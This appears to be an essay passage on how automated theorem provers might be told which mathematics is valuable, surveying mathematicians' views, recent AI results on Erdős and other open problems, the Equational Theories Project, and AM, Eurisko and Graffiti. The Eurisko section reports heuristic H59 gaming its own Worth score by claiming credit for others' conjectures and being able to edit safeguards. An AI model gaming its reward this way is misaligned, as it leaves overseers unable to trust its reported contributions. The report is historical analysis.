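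In *Beauty Is Not Simplicity* (2015), Matthew Inglis and Andrew Aberdein found that how simple mathematicians consider a proof is almost unrelated to how beautiful they consider it. They asked more than 200 mathematicians to think of a proof they had recently read and rate how well each of 80 adjectives described it. The ratings varied along four main dimensions, which Inglis and Aberdein called aesthetics, intricacy, utility and precision. "Beautiful" belonged with aesthetics, while "simple" marked the low end of intricacy. A preference for simple proofs is therefore a poor substitute for a preference for beautiful ones, even though simplicity seems easier to measure.

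Each participant chose their own proof, so the study examines how people use these words across many proofs and doesn't measure whether they agree about any single one. It still gives good reason not to equate brevity with beauty. Proofs can be very short and routine, or long and ingenious throughout. To measure beauty as these mathematicians used the word, a system would need to know how readers respond to a proof.

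### What readers come to understand

William Thurston, who won a Fields Medal for his work in geometry, saw people's understanding as the main product of mathematics. In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, he writes that mathematicians succeed if their work helps people think about mathematics more clearly and effectively, and that they aren't trying to meet "some abstract production quota of definitions, theorems and proofs". He compares producing theorems for their own sake to a beginner's computer project in which someone prints the first 10,000 primes and then realizes they didn't want the list.

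Thurston's main example is the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a huge computer calculation, and the proof caused a long controversy. Thurston thought the controversy arose because people wanted a proof they could understand, and had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true.

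Thurston had also seen new theorems drive mathematicians away from a field. Early in his career he worked on foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers, and quickly proved a series of major results. Within a couple of years people were leaving the field and advising students not to enter it, though he believed that many good questions remained. His papers assumed background that few readers had, and other mathematicians wanted to understand things and earn credit for themselves, not just receive answers. Measured by the number of important theorems proved, those years were a great success. A prover designed to maximize that number could drive people out of a field in the same way, and much faster.

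Understanding is hard to measure partly because it varies between people. Thurston lists seven ways to think about the derivative of a function, including as a slope, a speed, a rule for manipulating symbols and the best straight-line approximation. The formal definition does not preserve these differences. At a workshop in 1980, he could explain some parts of a proof to topologists in two minutes but needed an hour to explain them to analysts, and for other parts the reverse was true. Anyone who specifies understanding as a goal therefore has to state who should understand the mathematics and what they already know.

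*Mathematical Illustration* (2026) gives background that people who quote Thurston often leave out. He was replying to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had used his work on three-dimensional spaces as an example of a great insight without a fully published proof. He therefore had a personal stake in arguing that published proofs aren't all that matters in mathematics. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn object that understanding comes at many levels and that Thurston described the kind a teacher might want for students. They add that a mathematician of his extraordinary ability should be careful about generalising from his own needs. They also thought he wanted less emphasis on rigour, although his essay says he wasn't asking for weaker standards of proof.

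The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 is a good test of Thurston's view. Lean has certified that the theorem is true, but mathematicians are still working out a full exposition. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) calls this gap "understanding debt". Nobody can apply the idea behind the central construction to another problem until somebody understands why it works. Three days after the certification, Sahay, Sawin and Silberman proposed a large open collaboration, partly to produce a readable proof. This suggests that mathematicians want more than the certificate, as Thurston would have expected. The certificate is still useful to them because it shows that the proof is worth the effort of understanding.

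*Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (2026) argues that if a machine had produced a valid but opaque proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1990, mathematicians would have known that the theorem was true but would still have had to discover everything that made the actual proof important.

### Many kinds of good, and how they combine

Tao, in *What is good mathematics?*, doubts that any single quality is enough. He lists 21 things that "good mathematics" can mean, among them solving a major problem, inventing a technique, explaining a subject well, posing fruitful conjectures and settling a topic definitively. He ends the list with "etc., etc." and says there is no obvious way to rank the items. A field's most pressing need also changes. It may need a theory when it has many disorganised results, or solutions to important problems when it already has plenty of theory.

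Tao also imagines fields that pursue one or two of these qualities and neglect the others. They read like predictions of how a prover would behave with a badly chosen reward:

- A field that values generalisation refines its results endlessly and has no sense of direction.
- A field that values bold conjectures fills up with astounding ones that nobody can hope to prove.
- A field that values solved problems has a collection of unrelated solutions and no common theme.
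- A field that values unification keeps recasting old results in more technical language.
- A field that values elegance finds ever shorter proofs of classical theorems and produces nothing new.

Each is active and makes visible progress for a while. Tao thinks real fields mostly escape this fate because mathematicians in neighbouring fields, who have other standards, keep challenging them. An isolated prover with a fixed reward would not be corrected in this way.

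His main example is Szemerédi's theorem. Roughly, any set that contains at least some fixed share of the whole numbers contains evenly spaced sequences (such as 5, 11, 17, 23, 29) of every finite length. Erdős and Pál Turán conjectured this, partly in the hope of finding such sequences among the primes. Klaus Roth proved the case of length three, and Endre Szemerédi later proved the full theorem. Szemerédi's proof introduced a way to approximate any large network by a limited number of random-looking pieces, and others then used this method across graph theory and computer science. Hillel Furstenberg found a second proof by recasting the question as one about systems that change over time, and Gowers found another using waves.

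The primes are too sparse for Szemerédi's theorem to apply, but Ben Green and Tao combined ideas from several of these proofs to show that the primes also contain evenly spaced sequences of every length. One piece of their argument came from a paper that its authors had retracted because of an unrelated error. A proof checker would have rejected that paper's main result, even though the part Green and Tao needed was sound.

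Tao concludes that a result's value depends on both its own qualities and its place in a larger story. He tentatively suggests that there may be a single notion of good mathematics, because work that is good in one sense tends to produce work that is good in others. His case study can't establish this, because it follows one of the subject's great successes and doesn't show how many equally promising lines of work led nowhere. He also lists 21 qualities without weighting them, so they can justify almost any ranking. A system that used Tao's account would have to observe the statement, the proof and its readers, and then wait to see what the result led to, since he says that without hindsight nobody can be sure which results will begin a larger story.

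### Use in science

Some mathematics matters for its uses outside mathematics. Gangloff notes that scientists judge mathematics by how well it helps them build models, do calculations and make predictions. The physicist Eugene Wigner was struck by how often scientists find that the mathematics they need has already been developed. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics in the Natural Sciences*, he argues that mathematicians choose most advanced concepts because they permit clever and beautiful arguments, not because they are simple or come from experience, and that physicists then discover they need the same concepts to state the laws of nature.

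His standard example is complex numbers, which involve the square root of −1. Nothing in ordinary experience suggests them, yet quantum mechanics is hard to formulate without them. A theorem that Charles Hermite proved in 1855 later fit quantum mechanics closely. It concerns square grids of complex numbers that stay the same if one flips them across the diagonal and reverses the sign of every imaginary part. The theorem states that certain numbers belonging to such a grid, its eigenvalues, are always real. Seventy years later, physicists used these grids to represent measurable quantities. The eigenvalues are the possible results of a measurement, which have to be real numbers.

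Wigner was most impressed when mathematics gave correct results for problems beyond the evidence that had suggested it. Werner Heisenberg's original rules for calculating the behaviour of atoms did not apply to helium, which has two electrons. Max Born recognised the rules as the multiplication of matrices, grids of numbers that mathematicians had studied long before. He, Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan used matrices to build a theory that did apply to helium, and later calculations of helium's lowest energy agreed with experiment to about one part in ten million.

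These examples are a flawed guide to what is worth proving. Wigner says that physics uses only a fraction of mathematical concepts, and he doesn't count the ones physicists never needed. A theorem can also become useful long after it is proved. Hardy thought that Euclid's theorem had no practical importance, because an engineer would never need primes above a billion. Some internet encryption now relies on primes hundreds of digits long. A prover that selected theorems by their usefulness would need information from outside mathematics, and a selection based only on present uses would have given it little reason to keep Hermite's theorem in 1855.

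### From accounts to observations

A system can't observe all of these qualities at once. When an open-ended prover chooses a conjecture, it has only the statement and whatever its library contains about related ideas, so only parts of Hardy's and Poincaré's accounts apply. Once it has a proof, it can also look for depth, an explanation or a reusable method. Understanding, a place in a larger story and use in science appear only after other people have had the result for some time. They can show that a specification was wrong, but they come too late to guide the original choice.

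The accounts also differ in how well they separate the two test statements. By Hardy's standard both are shallow, so a prover that selected statements only for depth would have no basis for choosing Euclid's theorem over the other.

| What makes it valuable | What a system would have to observe | Euclid's theorem | The reversal fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden kinship | Statement, beliefs about what is unrelated, later use | One argument replaces an endless search for larger primes | Saves almost no work |
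| Seriousness | Statement and the ideas around it | Concerns the building blocks of arithmetic | Depends on base ten |
| Depth | All proofs, including unknown ones | Shallow | Shallow |
| Reusable method | Proof, and what people later do with it | Build something new from any finite list | Try every case |
| Explanation | Proof, and what readers find striking | Shows why every finite list is incomplete | Trying every case shows no reason |
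| Beauty | Readers' response to the proof | Surprising and economical | Tedious |
| Understanding | Readers' minds, before and after | Changes how a beginner thinks about primes | Adds a curiosity |
| Place in a larger story | Later work, over decades | Led to questions about how primes are spread out | Led to a small literature |
| Use in science and technology | The world outside mathematics | Encryption needs a supply of large primes | No known use |

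## Taking the questions from people

The simplest way to specify valuable mathematics is to give a prover questions that people have already asked. Nobody has to measure depth or beauty, because a mathematician has at least judged each question worth writing down. An open-ended prover also has to decide which definitions to introduce, what to report and when to stop. With a list of questions, the definitions are given, the prover reports the answers, and it can stop at the end of the list. A refutation is as welcome as a proof, since someone who asks whether a statement is true wants to know either way.

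### OpenAI's 4,000 problems

The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI posted in October 2026 came from this specification. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them, or about 9%. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of these results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the average cost of a result very roughly at $100 to $1,000. By their count, OpenAI presented 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and 27% as solved in special cases, and 78 of the results were counterexamples.

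According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error in one manuscript also broke a construction that two others relied on, so OpenAI withdrew all three. It repaired 14 other manuscripts within days. That is a small number of known errors for a release of this size, though only 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof.

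Some of the questions were among the most important in mathematics. One manuscript concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which control how evenly the primes are spread. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros in a certain vertical strip lie on its centre line, where the real part is ½. Mathematicians had previously excluded zeros only from a narrowing region at the strip's edge, and the new proof excluded every zero with real part above 7/8. Six weeks later, the proof of the full hypothesis made this theorem redundant. Its method may remain useful because it includes a new sieve, a tool for counting primes by filtering out other numbers.

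Other answers matter only because of the question they answer. One manuscript gives an algorithm for the Fourier transform, a standard step in signal processing, that is very slightly faster than the usual one. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) doesn't expect anyone to use it soon. He expects the papers to have practical value later and indirectly, once people understand their ideas well enough to apply them elsewhere.

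The Association for Human Mathematics, a group founded in September 2026, condemned the release and said that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Mathematicians had posed the questions, but a person can pose a problem without wanting a company to answer hundreds like it on the same day. Aaronson replied by imagining Hardy asking Srinivasa Ramanujan who had requested all his bizarre identities. That is a fair answer, but it also counts against this specification. Most of Ramanujan's identities answered nobody's question, so a prover limited to questions people had already asked would not have looked for them.

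### Seven hundred Erdős problems

A smaller experiment shows how many correct answers were worth having, which OpenAI's release doesn't. Paul Erdős posed thousands of questions, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects them on a website that marks each as open or solved. In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran Aletheia, an agent built on Google's Gemini model, on all 700 problems then marked open, and mathematicians graded its answers (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026).

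| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems tried | 700 |
| Answers that passed Aletheia's own checks | 212 |
| Answers that people could grade as right or wrong | 200 |
| Correct under some reading of the problem | 63 |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 |
| Apparently new | 5 |
| Substantial enough for a research paper | 0 |

In five of the 13 answers to the intended problem, Aletheia identified a solution already in print. In three more, it worked out a solution itself, but people then found earlier ones. Of the remaining five answers, which were new, two solved a whole problem and three solved one part of a problem. Feng and colleagues rate some of these new answers as exercises for graduate students. They single out one, Erdős-1051, as mildly interesting, and a team of people and AI systems later generalised it in a research paper.

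A major reason for the low yield is that problems listed as "open" on Bloom's site may already have been solved. The label means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a solution and found none. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) had already reported published solutions to ten such problems. A 1981 paper answers Erdős-1089 in a passing remark, apparently without its authors knowing that Erdős had asked. Erdős-397 turned out to be a variant of a problem from a 2012 contest that helped select China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Feng and colleagues suspect that people had also found the five new answers before but thought them too minor to publish.

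A weak prover will also tend to solve the least valuable problems on any list, because those are often the easy ones. An easy problem stays open for decades mainly when few people care about it.

This bias should shrink as provers improve, and there is some evidence that it has. In May 2026 an OpenAI model refuted Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought that this number could grow only slightly faster than n, but the model used algebraic number theory to build arrangements in which it grows faster than he thought possible. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) calls the problem simple to explain and mathematically deep. Liu reports that many mathematicians think the result worthy of a top journal. Erdős also posed the problem that became a contest exercise,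 so the fact that he posed a problem is weak evidence of its value.

### Correct answers to unintended questions

The largest drop in the table is from 63 correct answers to the 13 that solved the problem Erdős meant. The other 50, or 79%, solved a different version, often a trivial one. In most of these cases, Aletheia lacked information about the conventions of Bloom's site and used another legitimate meaning of a technical term. In others, the problem statement on the site, or Erdős's own, contained an error.

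Feng and colleagues mention Erdős-124 as an earlier example, in which the solution followed trivially from known results. The problem starts with some bases, such as 3, 4 and 7, and a list of all their powers. The sum of 1/(d − 1) over the bases d must be at least 1, as it is here (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1). The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of entries from the list, with each entry used at most once.

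The difficulty depends on whether the list includes zeroth powers. If it does, each base contributes a 1, and the list for 3, 4 and 7 starts 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27. A standard result says that every positive whole number is a sum of entries if no entry exceeds the total of all the earlier ones by more than 1. To check this, let x be any entry above 1 and let dᵐ be the first power of d that is at least x. The powers of d that come before x add up to

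$$1 + d + d^2 + \dots + d^{m-1} = \frac{d^m - 1}{d-1} \ \ge\ \frac{x-1}{d-1}$$

Adding this over all the bases gives at least x − 1, by the assumption about the total. That completes the proof.

Without the 1s, the argument fails. For the bases 3, 4 and 7, the numbers 1, 2, 5, 6 and 8 are no longer sums. Proving that all large numbers are sums becomes a serious problem, and it needs another assumption, because if every base is even, the sums are all even too. Erdős and three co-authors posed this harder version in 1996, but later restatements allowed the 1s. In late 2025 Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, proved the easy version with the 1s, and Lean accepted the proof.

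Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LeanMarathon*, call a related failure a "misformalized target", meaning a valid proof of the wrong theorem. In their system for translating papers into Lean, one agent compares each formal statement with the original before other agents start proving it. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) collects open problems written in Lean, along with easier variants. If a prover refutes a variant that mathematicians know to be true, one of the definitions is probably wrong.

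These precautions catch errors in translation. They would probably have missed the problem with Erdős-124, where the Lean code could match the published wording exactly and still not state the problem Erdős intended. A very short proof of a decades-old problem is a useful warning that it may be misstated, but some misstated problems are hard. Aletheia gave a correct, non-trivial answer to Erdős-75, a problem about infinite graphs, as Erdős had worded it in a 1995 paper. Feng and colleagues learned that this wording was wrong only when they consulted outside experts. Erdős had stated the problem correctly in two other papers.

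### Exhausting a finite space

People can also choose a whole family of questions and have machines answer every one. Terence Tao launched the largest project of this kind in September 2024. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) describes how volunteers and automated provers completed it in April 2025, with Lean checking the results.

The project concerns magmas. A magma is a set with an operation, written ◇, that combines any two elements into one. The operation need not obey any rules, but one can ask what happens if it obeys a particular law. Addition of numbers, for example, satisfies both of these:

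- **Commutative law:** x ◇ y = y ◇ x
- **Associative law:** x ◇ (y ◇ z) = (x ◇ y) ◇ z

One law implies another if every magma that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. The commutative law doesn't imply the associative law, because averaging two numbers is commutative but not associative. If x ◇ y is the average of x and y, then x ◇ y = y ◇ x, but (0 ◇ 0) ◇ 1 is ½ while 0 ◇ (0 ◇ 1) is ¼.

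There are 4,694 different laws that use ◇ at most four times, which is the smallest limit that includes the associative law. Each law might imply any of the other 4,693, so there are 22,028,942 questions. The idea came from someone who asked on the website MathOverflow whether any law lies between the associative law and the law that all products are equal. The organisers then chose a set of laws that suited volunteers and machines and still had some research interest. It includes one that Alfred Tarski showed to capture subtraction exactly.

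About 37% of the implications are true, and most of those are trivial. In the law x = y ◇ z, for example, x doesn't appear on the right side, so every element equals the same product and the magma can have only one element. The project found that 1,496 of the laws force this, some much less obviously. A one-element magma satisfies every law, so each of these 1,496 laws implies all 4,694. That accounts for 7,022,224 of the 8,178,279 true implications, or 86% (counting each law as implying itself). Only 10,657 true implications needed a direct proof, and the rest followed by chaining implications or reversing the order of the operation.

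Most of the false implications were also routine, since a small multiplication table or a simple formula refuted them. Perhaps two dozen, about one in a million of all the questions, needed delicate constructions of their own. The hardest was showing that law 1729 doesn't imply law 817, which took several months and more than 4,000 lines of Lean. The participants couldn't settle whether law 677 implies law 255 in every finite magma, but they guessed that it doesn't.

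Nobody had identified these cases beforehand as worth attention. They stood out because the easy methods had settled all the others, so working through the whole space revealed which cases were hard. Hardly anyone needs to know about laws 1729 and 817, but people had to invent new ways of building magmas to settle the question, and others can reuse them. The complete table is also more useful than its individual entries, since someone can use it to find every law between two given laws.

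The project also drew attention to some neglected laws. One defines what Bolan and colleagues call weak central groupoids. All the finite examples they found have n² or 2n² elements for some n, but they couldn't prove this always holds. *The Latent Space of Equational Theories* (2026) discusses two laws nicknamed Asterix and Obelix, where the first implies the second in every finite magma but not in every infinite one. People picked out these patterns, and the project had no rule directing the provers to look for them.

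A finite space gives the prover a natural place to stop, but somebody has to choose the space well. The million sums of two numbers below 1,000 also form a finite space, and computing them all would teach nobody anything. Once a space is exhausted, the next larger one is seldom the obvious choice. The 57,882 laws that use ◇ exactly five times would give more than three billion new implications. For those laws, the project only began to work out which ones force a magma to have a single element.

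### What a question fails to pass on

Taking questions from people works best when the asker knows the subject and cares about the answer. A list of questions often preserves only their wording and fame, and a famous name can cover several statements of very different interest. The Jacobian conjecture, for instance, says that a map given by polynomials can be undone by another such map if a certain determinant built from its derivatives is a nonzero constant. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude to find a counterexample in three dimensions, which also disproved the conjecture in every higher dimension. But Liu says that experts mostly care about the two-dimensional case, which the counterexample does not settle. Liu makes a similar complaint about OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which allowed an outside force and so solved an easier and less interesting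 version. Rewarding a prover for settling famous problems gives it an incentive to start with the easiest statement that shares the name.

Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a partial remedy, a set of open problems sorted into tiers of significance based on mathematicians' opinions. The tiers include the judgement that a bare list omits, but experts must spend time on each problem. Leech and colleagues could cite only AI models' opinions to support their figure that OpenAI's release covered 90 of the top 500 open problems.

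Good lists may also run short of problems. Bloom's site grew from 1,105 problems in October 2025 to 1,179 early in 2026, but Erdős died in 1996, so it can grow only as people find more of the questions he asked. Provers can move on to other collections. Zhang and colleagues report that AlphaProof Nexus, another AI prover, settled 9 of 353 Erdős problems and 44 of 492 conjectures from the *On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences*. The encyclopedia covers sequences of every kind, including Hardy's digit reversals, so a conjecture's presence there is weaker evidence that anyone is waiting for the answer.

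Fast provers may make mathematicians less willing to ask new questions in public. A student who announces a promising problem now risks having a company's model solve it within hours. In September 2026, Tao warned that incentives may now favour keeping research directions private, and that this would do lasting damage to the field (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Even an endless supply of good questions wouldn't require a prover to develop new concepts. A question uses existing definitions, and a proof answers it whether or not the proof introduces a better one. Hard problems have often led people to new ideas anyway, as Szemerédi's theorem did, and the sieve in OpenAI's work on the zeta function suggests that the same can happen with machines. But Epoch AI judged in mid-2026 that even the most impressive AI contributions had only applied known techniques. Under this specification, a prover that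 found a useful definition while answering a question would have no reason to name it, keep it or look for other uses for it.

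## Writing the criteria by hand: AM, Eurisko, Graffiti and HR

The first programs to choose their own definitions used criteria that their programmers wrote as lists of rules for what to try next and what to keep.

### AM and its 243 rules of thumb

Douglas Lenat built AM for his doctorate at Stanford (Lenat, 1976). The program started with 115 concepts that he thought a four-year-old might have, such as sets, lists, equality and joining two collections. It had no concept of number at the start and could not prove anything.

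Each concept was a record with about 25 slots, including a definition, examples, more general concepts and a Worth score from 0 to 1000 for how valuable the concept seemed. Most slots started empty, and all AM did was fill and check them. This created new concepts, for instance when AM filled the slot for special cases of sets.

AM kept possible tasks, such as "find examples of sets", on a list called the agenda. Each task had one or more reasons for doing it, each with its own rating, and a formula turned the ratings into a priority. AM repeatedly carried out the task with the highest priority, and doing so often added new tasks to the agenda.

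The criteria themselves were in 243 heuristics, rules of thumb that proposed tasks, created concepts and rated them. In plain English, some of them were:

- If ten times as many things fail a test as pass it, try a weaker test.
- If a function's outputs have an order, look at the inputs that give extreme outputs.
- A concept is dull if several attempts have found few examples of it.
- A concept is more interesting if AM has reached it in more than one way.
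- A combination of two operations is interesting if it has an interesting property that neither operation has alone.

Most of the rules for rating concepts derived a concept's interest from the interest of something else. Colton, Bundy and Walsh, in *On The Notion Of Interestingness In Automated Mathematical Discovery* (2000), count 43 heuristics that assess a concept's interest, and 33 of them work this way. One, for example, makes a concept interesting if it is closely related to a very interesting concept. The interest that these rules passed on had to come from the other ten rules, the starting Worths and the user.

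### From sets to Goldbach's conjecture

Lenat published a list of the 256 tasks in an unusually good run. The main line of development went like this:

1. AM looked for pairs of equal collections and found hardly any, so it tried weaker versions of equality. One of these compared only the sizes of the collections.
2. It then looked for a standard form, so that two collections would have the same size exactly when their standard forms were equal. Replacing every element by the symbol T does this. Lenat renamed the resulting collections "Numbers", with T, T, T as 3.
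3. Joining two such collections gave addition. Replacing every T in one by a copy of the other gave multiplication.
4. By running multiplication backwards, AM found all the ways to write a number as a product, and from these it built an operation that lists a number's divisors.
5. It sorted numbers by how many divisors they have. No number has none, and only 1 has exactly one, so AM lowered the Worth of both concepts. It found plenty of numbers with two divisors, the primes, and raised their Worth.
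6. The numbers with three divisors (4, 9, 25, 49 and so on) all turned out to be squares. AM conjectured that x has two divisors exactly when x² has three.
7. Among the ways to write a number as a product, exactly one used only primes. Lenat named this the unique factorization theorem.

AM next did the same with addition. Running addition backwards on all numbers produced what Lenat calls "hordes of boring conjectures", so AM restricted it to special cases such as even numbers. It then found that every even number it tried was a sum of primes. Lenat identified this as Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

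That name may be too generous, because the task list defines the backwards operation for sums of any length. Under that definition the observation is trivial, since every even number is a sum of 2s. But a footnote to a later task mentions sums of two primes. The list doesn't show which version AM had, so we can't tell from it whether AM had found a great open problem or a trivial fact.

In another run, AM's criteria were a better guide than Lenat's own judgement. AM focused on numbers that have more divisors than any smaller number, such as 12, which has six. Lenat considered this a waste of time, because he already knew primes were much more important. But AM found a regularity in how these numbers factor, and Lenat developed it into a small theory. He later learned that Ramanujan had defined the same numbers in 1915 and found the same regularity.

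### The decline into dull concepts

AM defined about 200 new concepts. By Lenat's count, about 130 were reasonable to look at, including about two dozen that were significant. The other 60 or 70 were worthless. They included the set of even primes, which contains only 2, and an operation that tests whether two things are equal and inserts the answer, true or false, into a third.

Some of AM's dullest output came from repetition. AM had an operation called Compose, which applies one operation after another. Its rules rated Compose as interesting, so AM composed Compose with itself, then composed the result with itself. This produced an operation that needs five other operations as inputs. AM also kept combining the empty set with other concepts and getting the empty set back. *Evaluating AM* (1978), a draft of the thesis's evaluation chapter, reports two moments of insight and about twenty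 times as many moments of "stupid misdirection".

AM's ratings partly separated good concepts from bad ones. According to the draft, all but two of the worthless concepts ended up with much lower Worths than the good ones, and AM spent about half as many tasks on a worthless concept as on a good one. But it kept producing worthless concepts. Runs ended after about 200 tasks because the computer ran out of memory, and by then the quality of AM's work had started to fall.

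Lenat also changed parts of AM to see which ones mattered.

| Change | What happened |
|---|---|
| Every starting Worth set to 200 | The same main discoveries, about three times as slowly |
| Random choice among the top 20 tasks | Discoveries came about three times as slowly |
| Priority based only on the number of reasons | Tasks with several poor reasons displaced tasks with one or two good ones |
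| Random choice among all tasks ever proposed, with every starting Worth at 200 | At least 100 times slower |
| Equality removed from the starting concepts | AM never reached numbers |

The exact Worths therefore mattered less than the reasons behind each task. These results are rough because Lenat himself judged what counted as a discovery and gave few precise figures.

### Three explanations

In his thesis, Lenat blamed the decline on a shortage of heuristics. He described the ones he had written as "compiled hindsight", since they came from the way mathematicians already worked. AM could create new concepts but not new rules for judging them, so its rules became less useful as it moved away from its starting point.

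Several years later, Lenat offered another explanation in *EURISKO* (1983), which points out that AM had really been editing short programs in the language Lisp. For example, its definition of a set of sets was a few lines of code that checked whether something was a set whose members were all sets. Replacing "set" with "list" gives a definition of lists of lists, which is also a sensible concept. Lisp is so close to mathematics that small edits to short, useful definitions often produce other useful ones. But AM's definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page as it built on its own results, and edits to long programs rarely produced anything worthwhile.

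This makes AM's early success look partly like luck. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and Brown conceded that any system generating enough short Lisp programs would produce some that an observer could interpret as equally sophisticated mathematics. They still found this property of Lisp interesting, and suggested looking for other languages that share it.

Ritchie and Hanna (1984) questioned whether anyone could tell from Lenat's account how AM worked. Some of the published rules depend on undefined properties, such as whether two expressions are "structurally similar", and much of AM's behavior may therefore have come from code that Lenat didn't describe. He replied that he had often coded several rules together, and that the 243 rules corresponded to about 150 pieces of code.

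It is also unclear how much Lenat steered AM. The thesis says that the program had no help from the user in its best run, and the draft chapter says that every reported discovery came from "totally unguided runs". But the task list for that run shows that the user gave AM better algorithms three times, for square roots, for factorising numbers and for finding divisors. The last two came just before AM discovered the primes.

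This help was probably minor, because a faster algorithm doesn't determine which concept a program pursues. The names may have mattered more. AM treated a concept's being named as a sign of the user's interest, and its rules then spread that interest to related concepts. Lenat renamed one concept "Numbers" early in the run, and nearly everything notable after that was about numbers. Colton and colleagues conclude that the user played a large part in shaping AM's search.

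These explanations are compatible. The Lisp explanation best explains why AM succeeded early and then declined as its definitions grew. But it can't be complete, because if good concepts had been that easy to find, choosing tasks at random would not have slowed AM down a hundredfold. The computer scientist Dietterich called AM a success in its behaviour but a methodological failure, because nobody ran the follow-up studies that could have shown what caused its successes and failures.

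### Eurisko and the heuristic that took the credit

Since AM seemed to need new heuristics, Lenat built Eurisko to find them. Every heuristic in Eurisko was itself a concept with its own slots and Worth, so heuristics could edit one another.

For years the results were terrible. Each heuristic was two large blocks of Lisp, one for when to apply it and one for what to do, and edits nearly always broke something. Lenat gradually split these blocks into many small slots, which reduced the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3. After that, edits produced useful heuristics much more often. This supports his view that AM had depended on short definitions.

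In one case, Eurisko tried to make a heuristic more general by changing an "and" in its conditions to "or". The new version's conditions were met much more often, but it was never actually relevant. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One ruled out replacing "and" with "or" in the conditions of a heuristic, and another ruled out changing the main connective anywhere. Most of these were too sweeping, so Eurisko applied each only some of the time and recorded how well it worked.

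Another heuristic, H59, is an early example of a system gaming its own score. It quickly reached a Worth of 999, close to the maximum, and at first Lenat couldn't see why. He found that H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a highly rated conjecture appeared. Lenat had wanted Worth to show how much a heuristic contributed, but the program calculated it partly from this list, which a heuristic could change without contributing anything.

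It was also hard to fix, because heuristics could edit all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard. Lenat eventually put a small part of the code where they couldn't change it. That blocks H59's trick, but it wouldn't stop a heuristic from earning credit, without any tampering, for a stream of dull conjectures that happened to be rated highly.

Eurisko's best-known success was in a space-battle game, where exploiting the rules was the aim. In 1981 it designed the fleet that won a national tournament. Under the rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the number of people aboard to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat credited himself with 60% of the win. After about every 12 hours of computing, he had gone through the results, removed heuristics he considered bad and rewarded those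 he liked.

In mathematics Eurisko did less well, although it wasted less effort than AM. In about 500 hours it examined a thousand concepts and rated 200 of them interesting, and people later confirmed those ratings. But it found no powerful new heuristics specific to sets or numbers. One of its more general discoveries was that if a program will run an operation backwards even once, it is usually worth looking for a fast way to do so. Eurisko derived this from the slowness of factorising numbers, one of the tasks for which AM's user had given it an algorithm.

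### Graffiti and the Dalmatian rule

The mathematician Siemion Fajtlowicz designed his program Graffiti for a much narrower task. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines, and an invariant is a number that depends only on how the points are connected. Graffiti proposed inequalities between sums of invariants and tested them on a collection of graphs. Fajtlowicz supplied the invariants, so the program needed no criterion for which concepts were worth having.

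Graffiti still had to avoid conjectures that were true but added nothing. One rule, the beagle heuristic, rejected inequalities whose two sides were too similar in meaning, such as one saying that a number is at most itself plus 1. Another, the Dalmatian rule, kept a new upper bound only if, for at least one graph in the collection, it was lower than every earlier bound.

Here is how the rule works on three small graphs. Let α be the size of the largest set of points with no lines between them. Suppose that a program proposes three upper bounds on α, in this order:

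- **n − δ**, where n is the number of points and δ is the smallest number of lines at any point. This is a valid bound because any point in the set has at least δ neighbours, and none of them can be in the set.
- **n − μ**, where μ is the largest number of lines that share no endpoints. Each of those lines has at least one end outside the set.
- **m/δ**, where m is the number of lines. Each point in the set has at least δ lines, and no line belongs to two of them.

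| Graph | α | n − δ | n − μ | m/δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Star with three arms | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Path with four points | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The first bound passes because it has no competition. The second passes because it gives 2 on the path, where the first gives 3. The third fails, since on every graph an earlier bound is at least as low. (Graffiti itself compared sums, so the quotient is only for illustration.)

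The two accepted bounds now give the exact value of α on all three graphs, so no other true bound can pass. The program can therefore stop conjecturing about α, at least until someone adds a graph. If the next graph is a pentagon, α is 2, but both accepted bounds give 3. The third bound gives 2.5, so it now passes. Whether a conjecture counts as new therefore depends on the collection, and even a clumsy formula can pass if it gives the tightest bound on a single unusual graph. Graffiti limited this problem by storing only graphs that had refuted an earlier conjecture.

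Fajtlowicz also filtered the conjectures himself. He left out those he could easily prove, recorded the rest in a document called "Writing on the Wall", and sent promising ones to other graph theorists. One of the recorded conjectures concerns the chromatic number, the number of colours needed to give joined points different colours. It says that

$$\text{chromatic number} + \text{radius} \ \le\ \text{maximum degree} + \text{frequency of the maximum degree}$$

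The degree of a point is the number of lines that meet at it, and the radius is the smallest distance within which some point can reach all the others. For a triangle, the conjecture is that 3 + 1 is at most 2 + 3.

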